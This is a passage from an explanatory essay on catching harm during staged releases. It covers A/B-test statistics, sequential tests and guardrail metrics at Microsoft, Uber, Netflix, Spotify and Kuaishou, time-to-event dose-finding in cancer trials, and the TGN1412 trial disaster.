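Here Δ is the smallest change the team wants to detect and σ² is the variance of the metric between users. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a change of size Δ.

If 1% of users normally have a crash, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. With 10,000 users per group, Δ is 0.4 percentage points, so the test can reliably detect only a rise of at least about 40%, from 1% to 1.4%. The last column below shows how many people in the treatment group have had a crash because of the new feature by the time the test reaches the required size.

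| Rise in crash rate | Users needed per group | Extra people with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (1% to 2%) | 1,600 | 16 |
| 40% (1% to 1.4%) | 9,900 | 40 |
| 10% (1% to 1.1%) | 158,000 | 158 |
| 1% (1% to 1.01%) | 15.8 million | 1,584 |

A small first stage limits how many people a bad feature can reach, but it catches only large harm. As the last column shows, milder harm affects more people before anyone can detect it, because the required group grows with the square of 1/Δ while the harm per user shrinks only in proportion to Δ. This is tolerable when the harm is a crash that wastes a minute of somebody's time, but 158 extra cases would be unacceptable if each were a serious injury.

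### Microsoft's four rings

Before Xia and colleagues introduced controlled rollout, teams typically released a new version to successively larger groups, called rings, and compared each metric before and after the release. Metrics vary so much from day to day that this comparison reliably detected only changes of 10% or more. Controlled rollout runs a separate A/B test inside each ring. When a feature passes, everyone in that ring gets it and a new test starts in the next.

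| Ring | Users | Duration | Detectable change | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfood (developers and staff volunteers) | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to 1 week | About 10% | People use the feature; no serious bug worsens a guardrail by more than about 10% |
| Internal (staff who use the product regularly) | Hundreds to thousands | Up to 1 week | About 10% | Same limit on guardrails; no drop in product use |
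| Insiders (outside volunteers) | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | About 3% for guardrails, 1% for success metrics | Metrics specific to the feature improve; nothing else gets worse |
| Production (the general public) | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | 0.5% or less | Success metrics or the feature's own metrics improve; teams may trade gains against losses |

The durations come from the sample-size formula. In the dogfood ring for Office 365, a test of one crash metric needed at least seven days to detect a 10% change. A second week added only about 20% more users and lowered the detectable change to about 8%, which Xia and colleagues judged not worth the delay. Later rings need at least two weeks, partly because some metrics take that long to measure. For example, a team can't tell whether users come back after a week until more than a week has passed.

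With 250 users per group, the formula gives the 10% figure for the first ring only if the metric's standard deviation between users is at most 40% of its average. Most of Office's guardrails are ratios, such as the share of a user's activities that end in a crash, and may vary little enough to meet this condition. For a crash that affects 1% of users, however, the standard deviation is ten times the average. A test with 250 users per group could then detect only a rise to about 3.5% or more, so a first ring of a few hundred employees can miss large increases in rare failures.

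Microsoft's system alerts engineers when a metric worsens by more than a preset amount, and teams can set it to shut down a rollout automatically if the harm is extreme. The pass criteria are strictest in the insider ring, where no guardrail metric may get worse. In the production ring, the test is sensitive enough to detect half-percent losses, and the team may accept some of them in exchange for gains in other metrics.

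### The Word app on Android

In 2017 the Word team tested a new default view for Android devices. It enlarged the text and gave the document more of the screen, which made editing easier. Most volunteers in the insider ring who sent comments said they really liked it.

The A/B test results were more mixed. Engagement rose among the roughly 30% of users who created or edited a document, but fell among the other 70%, who only opened and read documents. Switches to the other view within five seconds of opening a document rose by 13%. The team redesigned the feature so that the new view appeared by default only on documents the user had last closed in that view.

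One of the success metrics was about 2.5% higher with the new view, a highly significant difference. A team that looked only at that average might have released the feature to everyone. The feature harmed one group, which the average didn't show, as in Lee and colleagues' dose-finding simulations. The Word team noticed this harm because it had split its users into editors and readers and counted quick switches.

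### What the Office rollouts found

Xia and colleagues also analysed several hundred controlled rollouts from 2018 of Office apps, using a stricter significance threshold of 1%. In the two internal rings, 35% of rollouts had a significant change in at least one guardrail metric. The change was significant within three days in 79% of those cases, and by day seven in the rest. Most of these changes were between 10% and 50%. The team estimated that running for a second week would have revealed a guardrail change in only another 3% of rollouts.

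In the insider and production rings, about 30% of rollouts still had a significant change in a guardrail metric, mostly of less than 10%. The internal tests were too small to detect many of these changes, which supports using several rings.

The figures are weaker evidence of how much harm the method prevented. They count significant changes without separating damage from improvement. Some are false alarms, because with 20 independent guardrails, 18% of features with no effect would cross the 1% threshold on at least one. Nobody ran the old method on the same features, so the claim that it would have missed most of these changes is based on the team's experience.

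### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose an engineer checks the crash rate every hour and stops the release as soon as the difference between users with and without the feature is significant. The 5% false-alarm rate holds only for a single check at a time fixed in advance. Even if the feature has no effect, the difference drifts up and down by chance, and each check is another opportunity to find it large enough to count as significant. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks and about 37% with a hundred, and with enough checks a false alarm is practically certain.

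Waiting until an experiment ends to check its results avoids the false alarms that repeated checks can cause, but leaves users exposed to harm that was obvious on the first day. Sequential tests allow checks at any time by requiring stronger evidence. Uber, the ride-hailing company, uses one called the mixture sequential probability ratio test, described in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019).

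After each batch of data, the test calculates how probable the results would be if the feature had some effect δ, and divides that by how probable they would be if it had no effect. This ratio starts at 1. Because δ is unknown, the test averages the ratio over a range of plausible effects, which is the "mixture" in the test's name.

If the feature has no effect, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where the expected amount after the next bet is always the current amount. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. So if the alarm goes off only when the ratio reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often anyone checks the ratio.

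For averages over large groups, the ratio reaches 1/α when the observed difference exceeds

√[ (V(V + τ)/τ) × (−2 log α − log(V/(V + τ))) ]

Here α is the permitted false-alarm rate, V is the variance of the observed difference, which shrinks as users accumulate, and τ is the variance of the effects the team considers plausible. With α at 5%, the difference must reach at least 3.0 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single look.

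A test that is checked repeatedly needs more users to detect a mild harm than one checked only once. For an 80% chance of detection, Zhao and colleagues' approximation gives about 25σ²/Δ² users per group, compared with 16σ²/Δ² for a single check. Detecting the rise from 1% to 1.1% could therefore take 250,000 users per group instead of 158,000. Repeated checks detect a much larger harm long before the test reaches that size.

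The test also assumes that observations are independent, which is wrong if one person opens the app 30 times a week. Uber's correction splits users at random into groups, recalculates the average with each group left out in turn, and uses the spread of those averages to estimate the variance. In a trial with hourly checks on a week of real data, the uncorrected test raised too many false alarms, while the corrected test kept the false alarm rate below 5%.

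### Netflix's tests on live software

Netflix first gives a new version of its app to a small random group of users and compares them with a similar group on the old version. Engineers call this a canary test. If the new version does worse, Netflix stops the release.

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, found that Netflix's developers were repeatedly checking tests designed to be checked only once. Their replacement is a sequential test, which allows repeated checks and compares the whole distribution of outcomes instead of the average. For example, suppose every film used to start two seconds after the viewer pressed play, but in the new version 95% start in 1.5 seconds and 5% take 11.5 seconds. The average is still two seconds, so comparing averages would miss the long delays.

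The method draws a confidence band around the difference between the two versions, which narrows as data arrive. It raises an alarm once the band shows that the new version is worse than the old one at any point in the range. It clears the new version once the band rules out any harm above a tolerance the developer has chosen. The second rule amounts to a non-inferiority test that engineers can run as often as they like.

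With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and 99% confidence, the test is certain to reach a verdict by about 58,000 plays per group. An equivalent test that checks the data only once needs about 19,000, but a popular streaming service collects 58,000 plays quickly.

In one case, the test detected slower starts after about 65 seconds. The typical delay had grown by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, the test took about 11 seconds to catch a bug that stopped films from playing on some devices. According to Lindon and colleagues, Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Both examples are successes chosen by the method's developers, so they show what it can do on a busy service but not how often it misses a problem. Tests on rarely used devices take much longer because the data arrive slowly.

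Netflix has since refined the approach. Lindon and Malek, in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*, provide sequential tests for counts, such as errors per software version, that allow for changes in the rate over time. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) uses regression adjustment to shorten canary tests by removing variation that other measurements can explain.

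Spotify chose group sequential tests instead, which spread the permitted false-alarm rate over a series of interim checks. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* says the choice of test should depend on whether data arrive in batches or continuously and whether the company can estimate the maximum number of users in advance.

### Three rules for letting in more users

A company can use a sequential test to decide when to stop, but the test may raise no alarm only because there is too little data. The company therefore still needs a rule for when to enlarge the release, and Zhao and colleagues compare three such rules.

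The time rule follows a fixed schedule. For example, 1% of users get the feature on the first day, 5% on the second, 20% on the third and 50% on the fourth, provided there is no alarm. The rule is easy to understand, but it doesn't slow down when early results look worrying or speed up when they look good.

Under the power rule, the platform enlarges the release to the number of users needed to detect a chosen level of harm by a deadline, such as a 2% drop within a week. Each stage has a limit on how many users it can include. If the observed difference is already larger than 2%, fewer users are enough to confirm it, so the platform admits fewer.

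The risk rule starts from the damage the company is willing to accept. It requires

P(Nδ ≤ −C | data) ≤ R

where N is the number of users who will have had the feature, δ is the change per user, C is the largest acceptable loss and R is the accepted probability of exceeding it. Suppose Uber accepts a 10% chance of losing more than 1,000 trips. After the first day, its best estimate is that the feature has no effect, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. There is then a 10% chance that the true loss exceeds 0.64 trips per 100 users, so the rule allows up to 1,000/0.0064, or about 156,000 users. If another day's data halve the standard deviation without changing the estimate, the limit doubles to 312,000. If they also shift the estimate to a loss of 0.3 points, it goes back to about 161,000.

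The risk rule needs a prior belief about δ before the first stage. Zhao and colleagues began their tests by assuming that the feature was harmful, which made the first steps cautious.

They simulated 200 rollouts of a harmless feature and 200 of a harmful one under each rule, using real Uber data and adding an artificial worsening of 5% on average:

| Rule | Harmful feature: hours to detection | Harmless feature: hours to full release | Harmful rollouts that exceeded the loss limit |
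|---|---|---|---|
| Time (1%, 5%, 20%, 50%) | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Time (1%, 10%, 20%, 50%) | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk | 44 | 52 | 12% |

All the rules caught at least 97% of harmful features. As Zhao and colleagues conclude, only the risk rule kept the chance of excessive loss consistently near the 10% target. But the slower time schedule exceeded the loss limit no more often than the risk rule did. It exceeded the limit 12% of the time here and 5% on artificial data, where the risk rule did so 10% of the time. The risk rule's advantage was that it found harmful features 14 hours sooner than the slow schedule and released harmless ones 15 hours sooner. Zhao and colleagues consider the time rule safe enough for most purposes and recommend starting with it.

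Under all three rules, the last step goes from 50% of users to 100%, which removes the control group. Any harm that appears later is much harder to attribute to the feature.

### What happens with twenty guardrails

A company that cares about crashes, loading times, battery use and cancelled subscriptions will want a guardrail for each. If it runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a harmless feature, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If any alarm stops the release, the company will block most of its harmless features, and its engineers will learn to ignore the alarms.

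The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each of the 20 guardrails then gets 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but makes each test less sensitive. A single-look test would need about 300,000 users per group, instead of 158,000, to detect the rise in crashes from 1% to 1.1%. Adding a guardrail therefore makes the company slower to notice harm on the others.

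Schultzberg (2026) points out in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* that the need to correct for multiple tests depends on the decision. A single alarm is enough to stop an experiment early, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests and a correction is necessary. A release that requires every guardrail metric to pass a non-inferiority test doesn't need this correction, because extra guardrails can't make it easier for a harmful feature to get through. A feature that worsens one guardrail metric by the full non-inferiority margin has at most a 5% chance of passing that metric's test, however many other guardrails there are.

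Schultzberg also argues that if a feature really improves a success metric, releasing it is correct even when a guardrail test has wrongly passed it. This is less convincing, because a feature that increases listening by 2% but makes thousands of phones crash may well be a bad release. The 5% limit on each guardrail is the better reason for leaving out the correction.

Requiring a feature to pass every guardrail creates the opposite problem of blocking good features. If each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of clearing a harmless feature, the feature has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing them all. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the permitted 20% failure rate by the number of guardrails plus one. With ten guardrails, each test then needs about a 98% chance of clearing a harmless feature, which requires roughly 2.3 times as many users.

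Spotify's full rule allows a release only if all of these hold:

- at least one success metric is significantly better
- every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test
- no metric is significantly worse
- no check on the quality of the experiment fails.

The third condition blocks features that do a small but definite amount of harm within the margin, like the one in the third row of the listening-time table. Releases that aim only to avoid damage have no success metrics, so the first condition doesn't apply to them.

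Real tests at Spotify typically use fewer guardrails than the 20 in the example. In the 1,296 experiments that Schultzberg analysed, the median was two success metrics and four guardrails. The metrics were nearly uncorrelated on average, so calculations that assume independence should be roughly right.

Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to avoid damage to secondary "guardrail" metrics, such as crashes or user retention. If most of those rollbacks respond to real problems, guardrails prevent a great deal of minor harm. But the figure is the company's own, and it doesn't separate harmful features from harmless ones rolled back after a false alarm.

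### Optimisers that experiment on live traffic

In all these examples, people think of the feature and use a test to decide what happens to it. An optimiser can also propose the next version. In 2019 Benjamin Letham and colleagues at Facebook adapted constrained Bayesian optimisation to A/B tests, where measurements of both the goal and the constraints are noisy. Like other constrained methods, their method may try settings that break a guardrail, so a separate safeguard has to limit how many users those trials reach.

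*AgentX* (2026) describes a much more autonomous system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. AgentX is a group of AI agents that work on the software that decides which videos people see. One agent proposes changes, another writes the code, and a third runs the A/B test and decides whether to keep the change. A separate process rewrites the agents' instructions using records of earlier work.

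The coding agent makes mistakes that are hard to spot in review. Before Kuaishou added automatic checks, the agent could invent a data field with a plausible name. The code looked reasonable but would have read the wrong information or none. The company now expects every new strategy to have a switch that is off by default.

Once a change is ready for real users, AgentX uses a whitelist to restrict which settings the agents may alter. It first releases each change to a small share of traffic for a minimum period, and stops the rollout if monitoring detects instability. The evaluation agent then decides whether to keep the change, discard it or extend the test. It also records failures so that the agents don't propose the same harmful idea again.

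These guardrails are looser than Spotify's. Only severe damage blocks a change outright. Moderate damage sends it to a human reviewer, who can approve it if the benefit is large enough. The system also combines several business objectives into one score, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. Kuaishou argues that strict limits on every metric would reject too many good changes because of noise, and the arithmetic for ten guardrails supports this. But letting other gains make up for damage to a guardrail metric is hard to defend if that metric stands for harm to users.

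Kuaishou reports that three AgentX workers turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit for release in three weeks. It says these changes raised time spent in the app by 0.561% and brought in more than 100 million yuan in extra revenue a year. Both figures measure benefit to Kuaishou, and people may spend more time in an app without being better off.

Kuaishou also says that AgentX runs eight times as many experiments at once as an engineer working by hand. This affects safety even if each test is as careful as before, because the usual 5% limit on the chance of wrongly passing a harmful feature applies to each feature separately. If 100 proposed features each damage a guardrail metric by exactly the permitted margin, about five will pass a non-inferiority test.

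## What if harm shows only after the next decision is due?

Investigators in cancer trials usually watch each patient for dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) for 28 days, and sometimes for several months, while new patients keep arriving. *Time-to-Event Model-Assisted Designs to Accelerate Phase I Clinical Trials* (Lin and Yuan, 2018) gives the example of a trial with a 28-day window that recruits two patients a week. The doctors have to decide what dose to give about five new patients while they wait for results from the first three.

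If a trial counts patients who have had no dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) so far as patients without a DLT, every dose looks safer than it is, because pending outcomes can add DLTs but never remove them. This pushes the trial towards higher doses. Suppose a dose causes DLTs in 45% of patients, spread evenly over the observation window. A third of the way through, each patient has had only a 15% chance of a DLT, so there is a 61% chance that none of three patients has had one. By the end of the window, that chance is 17%.

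Leaving out the pending patients creates the opposite bias, because a patient who has a DLT counts immediately, while a patient without one counts only when the window ends. If ten patients start on the same day and two have DLTs in the first week, only those two have complete outcomes that week, so the estimated DLT rate is 100%.

### Pausing enrolment

The simplest remedy is to admit no new patients until every outcome is known, as the 3+3 rule and the standard version of BOIN do. This protects patients from an untested dose, but some get no treatment as a result. Zhou and Ji (2020) note in *Statistical Frameworks for Time-to-Event Dose-Finding Designs* that a phase I trial costs several thousand dollars a day to run, and that the patients it turns away may be deteriorating quickly and have no other treatment left to try.

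The rolling six design, a relative of the 3+3 rule, reduces the waiting by letting up to six patients take a dose before all the results are known. It counts the pending patients but ignores how long each has been in the trial. Yuan (2018), in the lecture slides *BOIN*, points out that this wastes information. With a 90-day window, a patient who has gone 87 days without a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) will almost certainly finish without one, while three days without one is very little evidence of safety.

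### Counting part of a patient

Time-to-event designs use each patient's follow-up time so far. The earliest, TITE-CRM, dates from 2000 and adapts the continual reassessment method. If a dose has DLT probability p, a patient who finishes the window without a DLT contributes a factor of 1 − p to the likelihood, the quantity used to compare possible values of p. A pending patient contributes 1 − wp, where w is the share of DLTs that would normally have appeared by now. If DLTs occur evenly over the window, w is 0.5 at the halfway point.

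For example, if a patient finishes the observation period without a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), the likelihood ratio for a true DLT rate of 30% over one of 60% is 0.70 to 0.40, or 1.75 to 1. If a patient is halfway through without a DLT, the ratio is 0.85 to 0.70, or about 1.2 to 1.

Lin and Yuan replace 1 − wp with (1 − p)ʷ, which is nearly the same number (0.84 instead of 0.85 in the example). With this change, a pending patient counts as exactly w of a patient without a DLT, so doctors can add up the fractions and look up the decision in a table printed before the trial.

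Suppose six patients have taken the current dose. Three have complete outcomes, including one dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), and the other three are halfway through the observation window without one. The estimated DLT rate and the dosing decision both depend on how we count the pending patients. Yuan gives BOIN's boundaries for a 25% target as 19.7% and 29.8%. For a 30% target, they are about 24% and 36%.

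| How the three pending patients count | Estimated DLT rate | Decision, 25% target | Decision, 30% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1/3, or 33% | Lower the dose | Stay |
| As three patients without a DLT | 1/6, or 17% | Raise the dose | Raise the dose |
| As half a patient each | 1/4.5, or 22% | Stay | Raise the dose |
| By the TITE-BOIN formula | 26% or 27% | Stay | Stay |

With a target toxicity rate of 25%, the same six patients can justify raising, keeping or lowering the dose. Even with complete data, one dose-limiting toxicity in three patients only slightly favours lowering the dose. Any particular order of those three outcomes has a 14.8% chance if the true rate is 35%, and a 14.1% chance if it is 25%. MD Anderson Cancer Center's *Modify the decision from de-escalation to stay* therefore lets trial teams keep the same dose, as doctors used to the 3+3 rule would expect, and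 reports that the change affects the design's performance very little.

### The exact TITE-BOIN rule

TITE-BOIN, the time-to-event version of BOIN, doesn't use the 1/4.5 estimate. It keeps all six patients in the denominator and adds a fraction of a DLT to the numerator for each pending patient. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BE-BOIN*, give the formula:

p̂ = [y + (m − T) × p̃/(1 − p̃)] / n

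Here y is the number of DLTs so far, n the number of patients at the dose, m the number of patients still pending, and T the combined follow-up of those pending patients, measured in windows. The preliminary estimate p̃ comes from the patients with complete outcomes and equals (0.5φ + y)/(1 + n − m), where φ is the target.

In the example with a 25% target, p̃ is 1.125/4, or 28%, and p̃/(1 − p̃) is 0.39. The three pending patients have 1.5 windows left between them, so they add 0.59 DLTs, and the estimate is 1.59/6, or 26%. The formula is an approximation that tends to err on the side of caution, since the full calculation would add only 0.49 DLTs.

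A trial also needs a rule for when too little is known to decide. TITE-BOIN originally paused enrolment if more than half the patients at the current dose were pending, so the trial in the example could go ahead. Chen, Chen and Zhang (2025) found that real protocols ranged from no requirement to having results for two thirds of patients. They recommend waiting if fewer than 51% of outcomes at the dose are known, or if the design calls for escalating the dose but any pending patient has completed less than a quarter of the window.

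With six patients, moving from 50% to 51% means waiting for a fourth result. Under the old rule, a trial could escalate the dose after three patients had finished without a DLT while three others were pending, and two or three of the pending patients might then have a DLT. Under the new rule, the trial in the example would wait, unless the DLTs already observed were enough to lower the dose.

The kidney-cancer trial *Sitravatinib in combination with nivolumab plus ipilimumab* used TITE-BOIN, with a nine-week window and a 30% target, because doctors expected late side effects from the three-drug combination.

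Lin and Yuan use invented data for a planned melanoma trial that watches each patient for dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) for three months. One of three patients at the second dose had a DLT. The other two had completed a third and a sixth of the three months, so the design counted them as half a patient in total. It estimated the DLT rate at 1/1.5, or 67%, and lowered the dose. If it had counted them as two full patients without a DLT, it would have kept the dose the same. The trial later returned to the second dose and chose it, with 3 DLTs in 12 patients, so the three patients who got the lower dose were probably undertreated. The trial finished in 14 months, compared with about 31.5 months for a design that waits for every outcome.

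How much a partly observed patient should count depends on when DLTs tend to occur. If half of them occur in the last third of the window and only a sixth in the first third, a patient halfway through the window should count as a third of a patient, and the estimate in the six-patient example becomes 1/4 instead of 1/4.5. Lin and Yuan tried estimating the timing from the trial's own data, but this barely helped because a phase I trial has so few DLTs.

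### How much safety does the faster trial give up?

BE-BOIN adds backfilling to TITE-BOIN. When escalation pauses, new patients can take a lower dose that has already appeared safe and shown some sign of working. They get treated, and the trial collects more data on doses it would otherwise have stopped testing.

Chen and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. BF-BOIN also backfills but waits for complete outcomes from each escalation cohort before choosing the next dose. TITE-BOIN doesn't backfill, and BE-CRM combines backfilling with TITE-CRM. The simulations had five doses, a 25% target, a three-month window and two new patients a month. Thirty patients took part in the escalation, and another 40 were then split at random between the chosen maximum tolerated dose (MTD) and the dose below it. These are averages over eight scenarios, each simulated 10,000 times. The last three columns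 cover both phases of the trial:

| Design | Chose the correct MTD | Patients overdosed | Total patients | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF-BOIN (waits) | 56.1% | 10.6 | 83 | 64.5 |
| BE-BOIN | 55.4% | 10.3 | 79 | 49.6 |
| TITE-BOIN | 52.6% | 11.5 | 69 | 51.2 |
| BE-CRM | 52.0% | 14.2 | 79 | 48.4 |

In the simulation, BE-BOIN saved 15 months compared with BF-BOIN, with almost no loss of accuracy and no more overdoses, so waiting for every result added very little safety. BE-CRM overdosed about four more patients per trial, but it was much better when the highest dose was the right one (87% correct, against 68% for BE-BOIN). This fits the earlier finding in *Time-to-event Bayesian optimal interval design to accelerate phase I trials* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2018) that TITE-CRM escalates more aggressively and so underdoses fewer patients. Ying Yuan, who helped devise BOIN, is an author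 of both papers.

Chen and colleagues also varied the share of DLTs in the second half of the window from 30% to 70%. Later DLTs led to fewer overdoses, which is surprising because they make pending patients look safer than they are. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the design becoming more cautious when its data are less complete. In all of these simulations, however, the DLTs that mattered happened inside the window.

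### Harm after the window closes

Time-to-event designs still miss any harm that first appears after the observation window closes. Most trials use the first treatment cycle as the window, but Chen and colleagues cite a review of 36 trials of targeted cancer drugs in which 57% of severe (grade 3 or 4) side effects occurred after that cycle. Immunotherapy can cause hormone disorders 12 to 24 weeks after treatment.

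Late harm can exceed the harm a trial measures. Suppose a trial finds a dose at which 30% of patients have a dose-limiting toxicity in the first cycle, and 57% of severe side effects come later. If each patient has at most one severe side effect, about 70% of patients will eventually have one (0.30/0.43).

The trial team can lengthen the window if late DLTs start to appear. TITE-BOIN's decision table still works, because it measures follow-up as a fraction of the window. But some patients who were counted as safe become pending again. If the window grows from 21 days to 63, a patient on day 30 goes from having completed follow-up to being 48% of the way through it. The amendment can only help later patients, and it depends on someone continuing to examine patients after their official follow-up ends.

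A longer window also won't catch harm that never meets the definition of a DLT. Moderate diarrhoea that lasts for months may not count as severe on any day, yet it may lead patients to skip doses or stop taking the drug.

### Project Optimus

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started Project Optimus to change how companies choose doses for cancer drugs. Looking for the maximum tolerated dose works badly for many targeted drugs. Their benefit may level off at a lower dose, and their side effects tend to build up over months rather than appear as dose-limiting toxicities in the first cycle. The highest dose that patients can tolerate for 28 days may therefore be a poor choice for a year of treatment. The FDA wants companies to compare several doses for both benefit and harm before choosing one.

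The comparison requires a judgement about how much harm a given benefit is worth. Chen and colleagues give 100 points to a patient who responds without toxicity, 60 to one who responds with toxicity, 40 to one who has neither, and 0 to one who has toxicity and no response. A dose with a 50% response rate and 30% toxicity scores 58 on average. A lower dose with a 45% response rate and 15% toxicity scores 61, so it ranks higher even though fewer patients respond to it.

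Even a design made for this purpose can miss the best dose. BE-BOIN chose the best dose 64% of the time on average when that dose was the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) or one level below it. When the best dose was two levels below the MTD, BE-BOIN chose it 10.5% and 22% of the time in the two scenarios tested, because the final phase compared only the estimated MTD and the dose just below it.

Sotorasib, a lung-cancer drug made by Amgen, shows how hard the question is to settle with real patients. In its phase I trial, nobody had a dose-limiting toxicity at any dose up to 960 mg a day, so Amgen took the highest dose forward. Blood levels of the drug were only a little higher at 960 mg than at the lower doses, which suggested that patients might do as well on less. The FDA approved 960 mg in 2021 but required Amgen to compare it with a lower dose.

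Amgen randomly assigned 209 patients to 960 mg or 240 mg in its CodeBreaK 100 study. Tumours shrank substantially in 33% of patients on the higher dose and 25% on the lower. The typical time before the cancer progressed or the patient died was 5.4 months on 960 mg and 5.6 on 240 mg. Median survival was 13.0 months on the higher dose and 11.7 on the lower. Diarrhoea was more common on the higher dose. The FDA accepted the comparison in 2023, and the dose stayed at 960 mg.

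These results leave open whether a quarter of the dose works as well. With about 105 patients per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in response rates runs from roughly 4 percentage points in favour of 240 mg to 20 in favour of 960 mg. The comparison came after approval, so ordinary patients were taking 960 mg while the question was unresolved.

### Late harm online

Online experiments have pending outcomes too, such as whether people still use an app after 28 days. Early behaviour can also mislead. People often click on a new button because it is new, and this novelty effect fades within days or weeks. Other changes look good at first but do harm later as users learn from them.

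Showing more adverts, for example, usually raises revenue at once, but if the adverts are poor, people gradually learn to ignore them. Suppose extra adverts raise revenue by 3% in a two-week test, but users eventually click 5% less often. Revenue then ends up about 2% lower than before the change (1.03 × 0.95 = 0.98).

Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang of Google measured this learning in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015). In one method, they showed two groups different adverts for a long period and then switched both to the same adverts. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had learned. They also measured it while the experiment was still running, by comparing people who had seen the new version for weeks with a fresh random group seeing it for the first time that day.

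They found that people became more or less willing to click depending on the quality of the adverts they had already seen, including the pages the adverts led to. The team used these experiments to build a model that predicts the long-term change from measures available in a short test. Google then halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages, a change that would have looked bad in a short-term test of revenue. The method misses the effect on people who stop using the site altogether, because they drop out of the comparison of clicks.

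### When can an early measure stand in for a late one?

Google's quality measures are surrogates, early outcomes that stand in for a later one. Doctors use surrogates too. If tumours take too long to shrink, Chen and colleagues allow a trial to open a dose for backfilling based on an early sign, such as how many target receptors the drug occupies.

A surrogate has to do more than predict the late outcome. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out a strict condition, which is that once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a person received must add nothing to the prediction. In practice, the treatment has to affect the late outcome only through the surrogate. In a simple linear model, its total effect on the late outcome is

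b × (effect on the surrogate) + d

where b is how much the late outcome changes with the surrogate, and d is the effect that bypasses it. A short test measures only the effect on the surrogate. The company takes b from past data and assumes that d is zero.

Suppose each extra percentage point of weekly use has gone with half a point more retention after a year. A new feature raises weekly use by 2 points, so the model predicts a 1-point gain in retention. But the feature works by sending people constant notifications, and the annoyance lowers long-run retention by 3 points, which turns the predicted gain into a net loss of 2 points. Weekly use was an accurate surrogate for earlier features, which raised it by making the app better, but relying on it here would lead to approving a feature that reduces retention.

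To protect against late harm, a company or trial team has to assume that the surrogate covers every important route to that harm, and that b will be the same for the new action as it was for the old ones. If some harm may bypass the surrogate, the team needs an upper limit on that harm. Data from the short test can't supply this limit, much as SafeOpt can't safely learn its Lipschitz bound from its own trials. Past data support both assumptions least when the action is of a new kind.

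A company can check these assumptions by keeping a small random group on the old version for months after the release. If the feature lowers retention, comparing this group with everyone else will reveal it, and the company can withdraw the feature. But by then nearly all its users will have had the feature for months.

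## Where has serious harm got past the safeguards?

Even fast harm can get past a safeguard. In two early drug trials and two software releases, the harm came within days or even minutes. Official investigators or the companies themselves later worked out why.

### TGN1412: six people in quick succession

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy volunteers took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, at Northwick Park Hospital in London. TGN1412 was an antibody that strongly activates T cells, a type of immune cell. Its maker, TeGenero, hoped it would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Six volunteers got the drug and two got a placebo.

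The six volunteers given the drug soon had a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release a flood of signalling molecules called cytokines and the inflammation damages organs. *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006) describes multi-organ failure in all six. They survived, but *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (Outsourcing-Pharma, 2006) mentions amputated fingers and toes. The two volunteers on placebo had no such reaction.

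The starting dose of the drug TGN1412 was a fraction of the dose that animal tests had suggested was harmless. The article *TGN1412* suggests that the drug was far more potent in people because of a subtle difference between the human and monkey versions of its target. Dividing the harmless animal dose by a safety factor may not make up for such a difference. If people are 1,000 times as sensitive to a drug as monkeys, a hundredth of the monkeys' harmless dose is still ten times too much.

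The monkeys had released small amounts of cytokines, which was a hint of trouble. The article argues that this should have prompted more caution and that the researchers did too few tests on human cells. A British expert group led by Gordon Duff found no evidence of any cause other than the drug's action on its intended target. According to Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*, investigators eventually reproduced the effect in the laboratory, so the right test on human cells might have given a warning.

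The harm was much worse because the clinic dosed the volunteers so close together that it couldn't use the first one's reaction to protect the others. For trials of this type, Duff's group recommended sentinel dosing, in which one volunteer takes the drug first and nobody else does until a reaction has had time to develop. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, the group also suggested that some drugs affecting the immune system should first be given to patients with the disease instead of healthy volunteers.

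European regulators issued a guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007. The current version, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), says a healthy volunteer's first dose should normally be too low to have the drug's intended effect. Investigators who want to start higher must give a robust scientific reason.

### BIA 10-2474: harm on the fifth day

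The 2017 version followed a second disaster. In January 2016 a healthy volunteer died in a trial in Rennes, France, that had started with a very cautious dose. A specialist French firm, Biotrial, ran the trial for the Portuguese company Bial, which hoped to use the drug, BIA 10-2474, against nerve pain. The drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis.

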